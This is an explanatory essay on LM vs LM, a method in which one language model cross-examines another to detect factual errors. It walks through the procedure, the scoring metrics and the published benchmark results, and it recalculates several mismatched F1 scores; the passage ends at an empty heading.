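# Cross-Examining Language Models to Detect Factual Errors

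## Why contradictions can reveal a false claim

Cross-examination is a method for detecting factual errors in what a language model writes. One model, the examiner, questions another, the examinee, about a single claim the examinee has made, and judges from the answers whether the claim is true. The two can be the same model with different prompts. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, which assumes that a false claim will probably conflict with other statements the same model makes.

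### Why models state false things fluently

A language model generates text by predicting likely next words. Its developers first fit it to a very large body of text (pretraining) and then adjust its behaviour (post-training). A fluent statement that is false or unsupported is usually called a hallucination. Older, cruder models often produced visible nonsense when they went wrong, as Alansari and Luqman note in their survey of the field, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), but a false sentence from a modern model reads just like a true one.

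In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Dates appear throughout the training text, so the model gets the format right. But a particular person's birthday may appear there once or never, and it can't be predicted from other people's birthdays.

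"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also proves a lower bound on how often a pretrained model generates errors. If the model is used to sort a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, the rate at which it generates errors is, up to small corrections, at least twice the rate at which it missorts. When nothing separates true dates from false ones, the model sorts them little better than chance, and the bound approaches 100%. The paper also gives a more concrete bound for arbitrary facts of this kind: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

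A model could escape the bound by answering "I don't know", and post-training could in principle teach it to. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the usual scoring discourages this. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Without such credit, abstaining earns nothing, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

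### Checking without a reference text

Cohen and colleagues tested their method on closed-book question answering. The model gets a question without an article to read or a search engine, so it has to answer from what it learned in pretraining and stored in its parameters. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, named the task after closed-book exams. They found that T5, a Google model, could compete with systems that looked things up. They also noted that an open-book system can usually show which text it used, while a closed-book model cannot and "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure".

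Looking a claim up is probably the better check when a good source exists, but sometimes there is none. In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) had several models of that year write encyclopedia-style descriptions, and collected pairs of sentences in which a model contradicted itself. For 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions, they found no text on Wikipedia or through a web search that could settle the matter. A method that needs only more answers from the model can still be used in those cases.

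### The witness and the model

The idea comes from the courtroom, where a cross-examiner tries to lead a witness into making two statements that cannot both be true. Cohen and colleagues quote the question that follows, "Were you lying then or are you lying now?"

The comparison with a lying witness is useful up to a point. The witness knows the truth and is hiding it, but a model that gives three birthdays for one man is not, as far as anyone can tell, hiding the correct one. Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* calls arbitrary errors of this sort "confabulation" and traces them to the randomness in how a model generates text. Because a guessing model hasn't prepared a story to keep straight, as a liar usually has, its answers may quickly contradict each other. But the model may have no correct answer for questioning to draw out, and its answers to the examiner's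 questions may be guesses too.

A model can also have learned a falsehood from its training text, in which case it will keep repeating the same mistake, like an honest witness with a bad memory. In court, counsel asks the questions and a judge or jury decides, but here the examiner does both.

### What a contradiction proves

A contradiction here is a pair of statements by the examinee that cannot both be true. At least one must be false, but we can't tell which from the contradiction alone. Mündler and colleagues give an example from ChatGPT, which put the PlayStation 4 in the eighth generation of PlayStation consoles in one sentence and in the fourth in another. The fourth is correct. If that had been the original claim, an examiner that rejected it because of the contradiction would have rejected a true claim.

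Both statements in a contradiction can also be false, as Mündler and colleagues found in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions. In the rest, exactly one sentence was false, so a sentence picked at random from a contradictory pair had about an 82% chance of being false. That is a strong reason to suspect either sentence, though the figure comes from one 2023 model and one kind of text.

A conflict is less direct evidence against a claim when it depends on several statements. Suppose the examinee claims that a chemist was born in 1960 and later answers that she received her doctorate in 1971. These statements conflict only if we assume that nobody receives a doctorate at eleven, and the examiner has to supply that premise. Each additional statement or premise may itself be the mistake. If two of the examinee's other answers conflict with each other but not with the claim, this directly shows only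 that the examinee is unreliable on the subject.

A claim can be false even if cross-examination finds no contradiction. The examiner may not have asked the question that would have exposed the error, or the examinee's false answers may be consistent with each other. For example, the examinee could give the wrong birthplace for someone and then name a wrong school in the same town.

Why expect contradictions to favour false claims, then? True statements all describe the same world, so they cannot conflict with one another. To contradict a true claim the examinee has to make a fresh mistake. To contradict a false one it only has to answer the right question correctly. If it gets such questions right 80% of the time whatever the status of the claim, a false claim runs into a contradiction at least 80% of the time and a true one at most 20%. The weak spot is "whatever the status of the claim",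 because a model that is wrong about one fact is likely to be shaky on its neighbours. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations by hand and found wrong side answers in only about 14% of the cases where the examinee's claim was right, and mostly in cases where it was false. (They had picked half of the 96 because the verdict was wrong, so the 14% is no more than a rough guide.)

### Asking again and asking around

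A simpler way to look for inconsistency is resampling, which means asking a model the same question several times and measuring how far the answers agree, as with the three birthdays. In the version Scientific American describes, a second model groups the answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "in France's capital, Paris" count as one answer and "Rome" as another. An examiner instead asks about connected facts. For the chemist, resampling would mean asking for her year of birth ten times, while an examiner might ask when she finished school or how old she was when she won a prize. Resampling cannot detect a self-consistent error, which is one the model repeats every time, but questions about connected facts might.

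### Contradiction as evidence

Since a contradiction does not settle which statement is false, the sensible way to treat it is as evidence with a certain strength. That strength is a ratio:

P(contradiction | claim false) / P(contradiction | claim true)

By Bayes' rule, a contradiction multiplies the odds that the claim is false by the ratio of two probabilities: that of a contradiction if the claim is false, and that of a contradiction if it is true. If this ratio is 1, the contradiction isn't evidence either way.

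In an example with invented numbers, 30 of 100 claims are false. The examiner finds a contradiction for 60% of the false claims, six times the 10% rate for true ones. That makes 18 false claims and 7 true ones with contradictions, so a contradicted claim has an 18/25, or 72%, chance of being false. Of the 75 claims without a contradiction, 12 are false, so the chance that such a claim is false drops from 30% to 16%.

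If the same examiner questions a better examinee, with only 50 false claims in 1,000, it finds contradictions in 30 of the false claims and 95 of the true ones. A contradicted claim is now false only 24% of the time, even though false claims are still six times as likely to be contradicted as true ones. The better the examinee, the higher that ratio must be before a contradiction justifies rejecting a claim.

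The 2026 article by Kalai and colleagues provides enough data to calculate real ratios for resampling, though not for cross-examination. Four models answered each SimpleQA question twice, independently. Each model then judged whether its own two answers were consistent, and if they weren't, the answer was withheld. The article reports accuracy and a score equal to right answers minus wrong ones, each with and without this check. The shares below are calculated from those scores.

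| Model | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Ratio | Wrong among answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68% | 14% | 4.8 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 14% | 4.8 | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 68% | 27% | 2.6 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 8% | 4.1 | 37% |

The ratios are approximate, especially Claude's, because the published scores have only two decimals. Even so, inconsistency was evidence of error in all four models. Passing the check was a weak guarantee of correctness, and the last column shows that more than a third of Claude's answers that passed were wrong.

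The third column matters as much as the second, because it shows how often a model that can answer correctly fails to do so twice in a row. Newer models still have this problem. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test from November 2026 that repeats easy questions many times. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right every time on just over 92% of the questions. When one correct answer among the repeats was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%. The questions cover arithmetic, reading and simple logic, so the gap does not carry over directly to factual recall, but it suggests that an examiner should expect some contradictions from an examinee whose claim is true.

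### How to score an examiner

Suppose four of ten claims are false. A detector ranks all ten from most to least suspicious, and the examiner rejects the first five, meaning it labels them incorrect.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is | false | false | true | false | true | true | true | false | true | true |
| Verdict | reject | reject | reject | reject | reject | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |

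Precision is the share of rejected claims that are false, here 3 of 5, or 60%. Recall is the share of false claims that the examiner rejects, here 3 of 4, or 75%. An examiner can buy one at the expense of the other: rejecting everything gives perfect recall and a precision of only 40%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, penalises such imbalance:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

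Rejecting all ten claims would still give an F1 of 0.57. An F1 score therefore means little without knowing what share of the claims was false, and the same score can be impressive on one benchmark and mediocre on another.

All of these figures also depend on correct labels. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 answers that automatic marking had counted as wrong and found that only 62% were. Others were phrased differently from the key or were correct answers missing from it, and some of the questions had no answer without more context. If a correct answer is labelled false, accepting it counts as a missed error and lowers the detector's recall, while rejecting it counts as a correct rejection.

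Precision, recall and F1 suit an examiner that answers "correct" or "incorrect". Many detectors produce a suspicion score instead and are usually evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. The toy example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a false and a true claim. The false claims at ranks 1 and 2 each score higher than all six true ones, the one at rank 4 scores higher than five, and the one at rank 8 scores higher than two. The false claim therefore scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Unlike F1, AUROC does not depend on the threshold for rejecting a claim or on how many of the claims are false.

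## How an LM vs LM examination runs

Cross-examination needs no training. An ordinary program sends prompts to the two models and copies each model's output into the other's next prompt. In the three pairings Cohen and colleagues used, ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) examined its own claims, GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) examined its own, and ChatGPT examined claims from LLaMA-7B, a smaller model from Meta.

### From question to claim

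The benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, but the examiner needs a statement to test. Some benchmark items are sentences with a gap at the end, such as "Bailey Peninsula is located in ____". The examinee fills the gap, and the completed sentence is the claim. For an ordinary question, such as where Bailey Peninsula is, the examinee is prompted to phrase its answer as a claim. The claim has to be a full sentence because the examiner never receives the original question and couldn't check a bare answer like "Antarctica".

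A full sentence can also contain more than the question asked for. ChatGPT's claim about who wrote the song "I'm in the Mood for Dancing" gave the songwriter's nationality as well, and a mistake in either part makes the whole claim false. Cohen and colleagues removed claims that were ambiguous or unclear. Outside a benchmark, the program can skip this step if the model has already written the claim as a sentence.

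### Setup

The examination begins with a prompt to the examiner that contains a description of the task, the claim and a request for questions. Cohen and colleagues worded this prompt quite differently for the two examiners.

The prompt instructs GPT-3 to imagine disproving a claim that someone says is true, and lets it ask any question for that purpose. The prompt then states the claim and ends by asking what GPT-3 would ask "in order to validate that", which is slightly odd because the stated goal is to refute the claim.

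ChatGPT's goal is to verify whether the claim is correct. According to its prompt, it should write short questions, and the user will reply with answers that should help it conclude whether the claim is correct or possibly incorrect. It should keep asking questions for as long as it is unsure.

GPT-3 therefore starts out trying to show that the claim is false, while ChatGPT's task is closer to finding out whether it is true. Cohen and colleagues report no test of either model with the other's prompt, so the wording may partly explain any differences in how the two examiners behave.

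None of the examiner's prompts include an instruction to look for contradictions or the information that the answers come from the model that made the claim. The case for the method rests on contradictions, but the examiner's task is to say whether a claim seems correct given the answers. It might reject a claim because an answer conflicts with it, because the answers sound doubtful, or because the claim conflicts with something the examiner learned in training. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that further analysis is needed to find out whether the examiner really uses the examination when it decides.

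The examinee then gets the claim and the examiner's questions, with the instruction "Please answer the following questions regarding your claim." Having the claim in the prompt, marked as its own, may make the examinee more likely to repeat it.

It isn't entirely clear whether the examinee gets the questions separately or together. The paper describes the program passing them on one at a time, but the prompt says "questions" in the plural, and in the ChatGPT transcripts the examinee answers a numbered list in a single reply. The choice affects the number of model calls and probably the answers too. In a single reply, the examinee can fit each answer to the ones already in the text, which it couldn't do if each question came in a fresh prompt without the others.

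### Follow-up questions

The program gives the answers to the examiner and asks whether it has any follow-up questions, yes or no. If the reply is yes, another prompt asks for the questions. The program passes these to the examinee, returns the new answers to the examiner and asks again. This goes on until the examiner replies no, or until the examination reaches five turns. (Cohen and colleagues don't say whether the opening round counts as one of the five. Most examinations were much shorter, so it probably made little difference.)

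The examiner writes its opening questions from the claim alone. It can question the examinee further about a suspicious answer only in the follow-up stage, when its prompt includes the examinee's answers.

The paper's main text and appendix differ on what the prompts contain. In the main text, every prompt to either model includes the output of earlier rounds. In the appendix's pseudocode, the examinee's prompt in a follow-up round contains only its previous reply and the new questions, without the original claim. Neither model retains anything between calls, so anyone rebuilding the procedure has to choose how much of the record to include in each prompt. Including all of it seems safer, since a follow-up question may refer to an answer from two rounds earlier.

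### The verdict

In the last step, the examiner gets the claim and all the questions and answers, along with a prompt to conclude, based on "the interviewee's answers", whether the claim is correct or incorrect.

In the published transcripts the examiner replies in whole sentences, often with an explanation, so the program has to search the reply for a verdict. It looks for "correct" and "incorrect", and also for "true", "false", "is not correct" and "is not true". A reimplementation should check for the negative forms first, because "correct" also appears in "incorrect" and "is not correct".

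If the program finds no clear verdict in the examiner's reply, it counts the reply as a rejection. A claim therefore passes only if the examiner declares it correct.

### Is Hera the Greek god of marriage?

In an early version of their paper, from May 2023, Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with the claim "The Greek god of marriage is Hera". The examiner's four opening questions are who the Greek god of marriage is, what Zeus's wife is called, whether Hera has any association with marriage, and whether any other gods or goddesses do.

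The contradiction appears in the first answer, where the examinee names Hymenaeus as the god of marriage. The second answer, that Zeus's wife is Hera, is irrelevant to the claim. The third answer, that Hera is the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family, partly supports the claim. The fourth answer is that besides Hymenaeus and Hera, there are Aphrodite, Eros and Harmonia.

The examiner then asks one follow-up question, requesting more detail about the role of Hymenaeus. The examinee repeats that he is considered the god of marriage. The examiner has no more questions and rejects the claim, on the grounds that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus, while Hera is the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family.

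The rejection depends on a premise the examiner had to supply, as with the chemist's doctorate in the previous section. If a goddess counts as a god and marriage can have more than one, then "Hera" and "Hymenaeus" are both acceptable answers. The examinee's own list of five figures casts doubt on the idea of a single god of marriage. The claim is wrong only if "god" means a male god, or if Hymenaeus alone holds the title.

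The question that exposed the contradiction was also just the claim rephrased as a question. Resampling might have found the same contradiction by asking a second time who the god of marriage is. None of the questions about connected facts produced a contradiction, and the follow-up only confirmed an answer the examiner already had. So the example shows how an examination works, but not why an examiner would do better than simple repetition.

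### The procedure as pseudocode

I followed the main text where the appendix differs. I also included the limit of five turns, which the appendix leaves out and which I took to mean five follow-up rounds. Each batch of questions goes to the examinee in one prompt.

```
examine(claim):
    questions = examiner(setup prompt, claim)
    answers   = examinee(claim, questions "regarding your claim")
    record    = questions + answers
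    rounds    = 0

    while rounds < 5:
        if examiner(claim, record, "Any follow-up questions?") is not "yes":
            stop the loop
        questions = examiner(claim, record, "What are they?")
        answers   = examinee(claim, record, questions)
        record    = record + questions + answers
        rounds    = rounds + 1

    verdict = examiner(claim, record, "Correct or incorrect?")
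    if verdict clearly means "correct": return ACCEPT
    otherwise:                          return REJECT

examine_by_majority(claim):
    run examine(claim) three times
    if at least two runs return REJECT: return REJECT
    otherwise:                          return ACCEPT
```

The procedure has no threshold to tune and needs no labelled examples. However, a single run gives only a yes or a no and doesn't show how suspicious the claim is. Cohen and colleagues suggest that one could extend the method to produce a probability. The number of rejections in three runs would already serve as a crude score.

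### Three runs and a vote

In the majority version, the program examines the same claim three times with the same two models and rejects it if at least two runs end in rejection. Since an unclear verdict counts as a rejection, it presumably counts as a vote to reject.

The three runs can differ because the program samples the examiner's follow-up questions, choosing each word partly at random instead of always taking the most likely one. Cohen and colleagues mention sampling only for these questions. If everything else was fixed, all three runs began with the same opening questions and answers, and a claim that prompted no follow-up questions got the same verdict each time.

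Suppose that a single run rejects a certain claim with probability p, and that the runs are independent. The chance that at least two of three reject it is then

p² × (3 − 2p)

If a single run has a 70% chance of rejecting a claim, the majority rejects it 78% of the time. Voting makes the more likely verdict even more likely, so it removes some accidental mistakes but slightly reinforces consistent ones. If the examiner misses a false claim in 70% of single runs, the majority would miss it 78% of the time. Runs that share an opening round are not fully independent, so the real effect in both directions should be smaller.

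### How long the examinations were

Cohen and colleagues report the following averages across their four benchmarks. The figures after the ± sign are presumably standard deviations.

| Examiner / examinee | ChatGPT / ChatGPT | GPT-3 / GPT-3 | ChatGPT / LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per examination | 7.0 ± 2.8 | 6.4 ± 4.3 | 6.8 ± 4.4 |
| Follow-up rounds | 1.9 ± 1.2 | 1.3 ± 0.7 | 1.6 ± 1.0 |
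| Questions per follow-up round | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 1.3 ± 0.6 | 1.1 ± 0.5 |
| Unclear verdicts | 14.8% | 9.1% | 10.3% |

ChatGPT asked for more follow-up rounds than GPT-3, which fits its instruction to keep asking while unsure. But in every pairing, the examiner wrote most of its questions in the opening round, before it had any answers. Multiplying the number of follow-up rounds by the questions per round gives about two follow-up questions per examination, so the opening round must have had four or five, roughly two thirds or more of the total.

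Unclear verdicts made up 9–15% of all verdicts but a larger share of rejections. The published detection scores imply that ChatGPT rejected about 33 of every 100 of its own claims. If the unclear verdicts come from the same runs, they account for about 15 of those 33, or nearly half. The share is about a quarter for GPT-3 and about a fifth for ChatGPT examining LLaMA.

Counting unclear verdicts as rejections by default seems to have been sensible, at least for ChatGPT. About 27 of its 33 rejected claims were false. Even if all 18 clear rejections were right, about 8 of the 15 unclear verdicts must have been for false claims, although only 36 of every 100 claims were false. An unclear verdict was therefore at least twice as likely for a false claim as for a true one, which makes it evidence against the claim.

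A newer model that follows instructions more closely would probably give fewer unclear verdicts. Because it would decide these doubtful cases itself, a system rebuilt with it might reject fewer claims.

### Counting the calls

The opening round takes two model calls, one for the questions and one for the answers. Each follow-up round takes three: the examiner's "yes", its questions and the examinee's answers. The "no" that ends the questioning takes one more call, and so does the verdict. With k follow-up rounds, the total is

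2 + 3k + 1 + 1 = 4 + 3k

The Hera examination would take seven calls with one follow-up round. An examination that uses all five rounds takes 18, because the program then stops without waiting for a "no".

If the program instead sends every question to the examinee separately, the examinee needs one call per question. The total is then 3 + 2k + q, where q is the number of questions, and the Hera examination takes ten calls. Putting the average lengths into the two formulas gives the approximate number of calls per claim:

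| Examiner / examinee | ChatGPT / ChatGPT | GPT-3 / GPT-3 | ChatGPT / LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in batches, single run | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Questions in batches, majority | 29 | 24 | 26 |
| Questions one at a time, single run | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Questions one at a time, majority | 41 | 36 | 39 |

Generating the claim adds one call. The majority version can use fewer calls by stopping when the first two runs agree, since the third cannot change the result.

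A single examination therefore takes about as many calls as asking a question ten times. But the prompts are longer because each one repeats earlier questions and answers, which API providers charge for again. Cohen and colleagues list this cost as a limitation of the method, and it is why they used only 1,000 questions from each benchmark.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists text-davinci-003 at $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words). If each call uses 300 tokens, which is only a guess, examining 1,000 claims with GPT-3 would cost roughly $50 with a single run per claim, or $140 with a majority vote.

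Nobody can now repeat the OpenAI experiments exactly through the company's standard service. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 on 4 January 2024 and has scheduled the last version of gpt-3.5-turbo to shut down on 23 October 2026. The prompts should work with any model that follows instructions well, but an examination with newer models may involve a different number of questions and cost more or less per claim.

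## What LM vs LM scored on four question-answering benchmarks

Cohen and colleagues ran most of their tests with the same model, either ChatGPT or GPT-3, as both examiner and examinee, using 1,000 random questions from each of four benchmarks. A good score in these tests can't come from the examiner knowing more than the examinee. All the scores are for models in use in 2023.

### The questions

LAMA contains factual sentences with a gap to fill, like the one about Bailey Peninsula. Trivia enthusiasts wrote the questions in TriviaQA, while Natural Questions contains queries from real users. PopQA turns entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, into questions. *Grad Detect* (2026), which tests a newer error detector on PopQA, notes that many of the questions concern obscure people and works, which models recall less well.

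The examinees' claims were false this often:

| Examinee | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 19.1% | 22.8% | 46.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-3 | 20.2% | 25.8% | 49.9% | 56.1% |

The two models were about equally accurate. Both made nearly three times as many mistakes on PopQA as on LAMA, so F1 scores on the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

### How the claims got their labels

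Scoring a verdict requires knowing whether the claim was true. A program first searched each claim for the benchmark's answer or a listed alias, such as "FC Tottenham" for "Tottenham Hotspur". Cohen and colleagues then read every claim that failed this check and corrected the program's mistakes.

The reading was worth the effort, because Roberts and colleagues found many acceptable answers among those that automatic marking had counted as wrong. Many later experiments omit this step. *Co-LMLM* (2026), for example, counts an answer to a PopQA or TriviaQA question as right if an accepted name appears in its first 100 characters.

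Nobody seems to have reviewed the claims that passed. For the question "Where is the Louvre?", the claim "The Louvre is in Lyon, not far from Paris" would pass because it contains the right answer, "Paris." An examiner would be right to reject it, but the rejection would count as a false alarm and lower the examiner's precision. Such cases are probably rare in one-sentence claims.

Cohen and colleagues don't report how many ambiguous or unclear claims they removed. In ordinary use, LM vs LM would also have to classify such claims, so the test was probably somewhat easier.

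### The simpler checks

The alternative to an examination that uses the least compute is to ask the model whether it is sure its claim is correct, yes or no. A "no" counts as a rejection.

Another check is to repeat the original question with an instruction to answer "I don't know" when unsure. If the model gives that answer, the check rejects the model's earlier claim. In a variant, the prompt also includes solved examples. Some give the correct answer, and others give "Don't know" for questions the model had previously got wrong.

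The last check multiplies the probabilities that the model assigns to the words in its answer and rejects the claim if the product is below a threshold. Cohen and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on training data.

LM vs LM ran all four checks on GPT-3 but only two on ChatGPT. It left out the other two because OpenAI's interface did not provide ChatGPT's word probabilities, and ChatGPT often failed to understand the task when the prompt included solved examples.

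These checks don't include resampling, the most obvious alternative to cross-examination, so we can't tell from the results whether questions about connected facts work better than asking the same question again.

Resampling might not have done well. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) tested SelfCheckGPT, a resampling detector, on three datasets. With GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, SelfCheckGPT caught between 22% and 47% of the errors. The questions differed from those used to test LM vs LM, so the results are only loosely comparable.

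### The scores

Each cell gives F1, followed by precision and recall in brackets, all in per cent. These are the scores for ChatGPT examining its own claims:

| Method | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 38.6 (82.3 / 25.2) | 29.2 (79.9 / 17.9) | 43.3 (85.2 / 29.1) | 49.1* (78.4 / 35.7) |
| "I don't know" | 50.7 (49.1 / 52.4) | 56.2 (48.7 / 66.5) | 61.6 (62.5 / 60.7) | 65.2 (70.0 / 61.1) |
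| LM vs LM, one run | 77.2* (85.1 / 70.7) | 76.8 (82.8 / 71.6) | 74.7* (74.5 / 74.9) | 80.2 (83.6 / 77.1) |
| LM vs LM, majority | 80.8 (86.6 / 75.8) | 82.6 (84.5 / 80.8) | 79.1 (82.3 / 76.1) | 85.4 (87.0 / 84.0) |

And these are for GPT-3 examining its own:

| Method | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 28.9 (74.8 / 17.9) | 31.8 (80.3 / 19.8) | 32.3 (74.9 / 20.7) | 34.8 (74.6 / 22.7) |
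| "I don't know" | 42.5 (43.0 / 42.1) | 46.7 (47.9 / 45.7) | 52.0 (60.9 / 45.3) | 43.7 (52.1 / 37.6) |
| "I don't know" with examples | 56.2 (71.5 / 46.3) | 58.3* (70.6 / 49.7) | 63.2 (70.0 / 57.6) | 50.6 (76.9 / 37.7) |
| Word probabilities | 53.2 (38.6 / 85.8) | 53.9 (39.6 / 84.4) | 63.4 (56.2 / 72.7) | 64.9 (60.8 / 69.7) |
| LM vs LM, one run | 74.1 (78.8 / 69.9) | 72.1 (81.6 / 64.6) | 68.5 (70.5 / 66.6) | 72.2 (75.5 / 69.1) |
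| LM vs LM, majority | 79.3 (80.7 / 77.9) | 77.2 (83.1 / 72.1) | 78.0 (79.3 / 76.8) | 76.4 (82.2 / 71.4) |

LM vs LM had the highest F1 in all eight comparisons, even with a single run. Its main advantage was recall. Only asking ChatGPT and GPT-3 whether they were sure of their claims missed 64–82% of the false ones. This check flagged few claims, but those were usually false, so its precision was high.

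An answer of "I don't know" was a much less reliable sign of a false claim. On PopQA, 52.1% of the claims GPT-3 rejected by answering "I don't know" were false, compared with 56.1% of all its claims, so picking claims at random would have worked slightly better.

Cohen and colleagues summarise their results as detecting over 70% of false claims with precision above 80%. ChatGPT's majority votes met both thresholds on every benchmark. GPT-3's majority votes fell just short on Natural Questions, with 79.3% precision, and its single runs never reached 70% recall.

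LM vs LM also tests a two-stage version intended to save model calls. The model first labels each claim as sure or unsure, and only the unsure claims go on to a majority examination. This fails because the first stage passes most of the errors. By the published figures, about 78% of ChatGPT's false claims on PopQA got through.

### Four F1 scores that don't add up

The asterisks mark F1 scores recalculated from precision and recall, because the published ones don't match. The largest discrepancy is for "Are you sure?" on PopQA, where Cohen and colleagues print 63.9. With a precision of 78.4 and a recall of 35.7, F1 is

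2 × 78.4 × 35.7 / (78.4 + 35.7) ≈ 49.1

An appendix reports how well each method accepted true claims, and its figures for this check agree with the printed precision and recall, so the F1 must be wrong. The appendix also correctly lists 63.9 as the score for "I don't know" on PopQA, and perhaps someone copied it into the wrong row.

The other large discrepancy is in ChatGPT's single run on Natural Questions, where the printed F1 is 77.7 instead of 74.7. The error may be in the precision rather than the F1. According to the appendix, ChatGPT accepted 86.7% of the true claims, which would put its precision at about 83%, not 74.5%. ChatGPT's majority figures for Natural Questions don't quite agree with the appendix either, so all its scores on that benchmark are a little uncertain.

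The remaining two differences are small (76.7 instead of 77.2, and 60.1 instead of 58.3). None of the four changes which method came first.

### Rejecting everything

An examiner could skip the questions and reject every claim. Its recall would be 100%, and its precision would equal the share of false claims, p. That gives

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

For ChatGPT on PopQA, p is 0.544 and F1 is 70.5, which is higher than either simpler check scored. The same calculation for all eight cases gives:

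| F1 | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: best simpler check | 50.7 | 56.2 | 61.6 | 65.2 |
| ChatGPT: reject everything | 32.1 | 37.1 | 63.7 | 70.5 |
| ChatGPT: LM vs LM, one run | 77.2 | 76.8 | 74.7 | 80.2 |
| GPT-3: best simpler check | 56.2 | 58.3 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-3: reject everything | 33.6 | 41.0 | 66.6 | 71.9 |
| GPT-3: LM vs LM, one run | 74.1 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 72.2 |

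On Natural Questions and PopQA, rejecting every claim scores higher than all the simpler checks for both models and comes within two points of GPT-3's single runs. Cohen and colleagues cite ChatGPT's 85.4 on PopQA, against 65.2 for the best simpler check, as an example of a large gap. The lead falls from 20 points to 15 when compared with rejecting every claim.

This also makes the word-probability check's score look too low. Its threshold was supposed to maximise F1, and a high enough threshold rejects every claim, which would score about 72 for GPT-3 on PopQA. The check should therefore have scored at least that, not 64.9. Perhaps the training questions contained a different share of errors. Whatever the reason, beating this version of the check is weak evidence about word probabilities in general.

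LM vs LM was much more accurate than rejecting every claim would have been. On PopQA, single runs with GPT-3 gave the right verdict on about 70% of claims, while rejecting them all would be right on 56%. For ChatGPT with majority voting, the figures are about 84% and 54%. Most of this difference doesn't show up in F1, which doesn't count the true claims an examiner correctly accepts.

LAMA and TriviaQA are better evidence for the method than PopQA. False claims were a minority on those two benchmarks, so rejecting every claim scores badly, and LM vs LM scored at least 30 points higher.

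### What the follow-up questions added

Cohen and colleagues also ran examinations without follow-up questions, so the examiner based its verdict only on the answers to its opening questions. They report that GPT-3's F1 on Natural Questions fell from 78.0 to 68.3, and conclude that follow-ups are important.

But 78.0 is the score for a majority of three runs. A single run with follow-ups scored 68.5, only 0.2 points more than a single run without them.

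The fair comparison for an examination without follow-up questions is a single run with them. The three runs in the majority version apparently differ only in their sampled follow-up questions, so voting without follow-ups would change nothing. Comparing an examination without follow-ups to the majority version therefore mixes the effects of follow-ups and voting.

| F1 | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
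|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: no follow-ups | 73.7 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| GPT-3: one run | 74.1 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 72.2 |
| GPT-3: majority | 79.3 | 77.2 | 78.0 | 76.4 |
| ChatGPT: no follow-ups | 75.1 | 75.5 | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| ChatGPT: one run | 77.2 | 76.8 | 74.7 | 80.2 |
| ChatGPT: majority | 80.8 | 82.6 | 79.1 | 85.4 |

On average, follow-ups added 1.4 points for GPT-3 and 1.9 for ChatGPT (2.6 if the printed 77.7 on Natural Questions is right). Voting added another 6.0 and 4.8 points, respectively. Cohen and colleagues give no margins of error, but ChatGPT made only about 190 false claims on LAMA, so its recall there is uncertain by roughly six points either way. A gain of one or two points on a single benchmark could easily be chance. Still, follow-ups helped in all eight cases, which suggests a small but real benefit.

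When GPT-3 was the examiner, follow-up questions mostly helped it avoid rejecting true claims. Without them, it caught slightly more false claims on three of the four benchmarks, but it also rejected about 35% of the true claims on Natural Questions, compared with 28% with follow-ups. When ChatGPT was the examiner, follow-ups helped it catch more errors, raising recall by two to four points.

In this design, the vote needs follow-up questions to make its three runs differ. Sampling the opening questions would also make them differ, so the original comparison could have included a vote without follow-ups. Such an examination takes only three model calls, so a vote over three would take nine, about as many as one full examination. Cohen and colleagues did not test this, but it would be worth trying given how much voting seems to help.

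The gain from voting is a little larger than expected, though. On Natural Questions, GPT-3's recall rose from 66.6% to 76.8%. If a single run has a 66.6% chance of catching each false claim, the formula in the previous section gives 74% for a majority of three. If some claims are easier to catch than others, the figure could reach 75% at most, still assuming the runs are independent. The extra couple of points could be due to chance, or the single run may have used different sampling settings from the three in the vote.

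### What happens with a more accurate examinee

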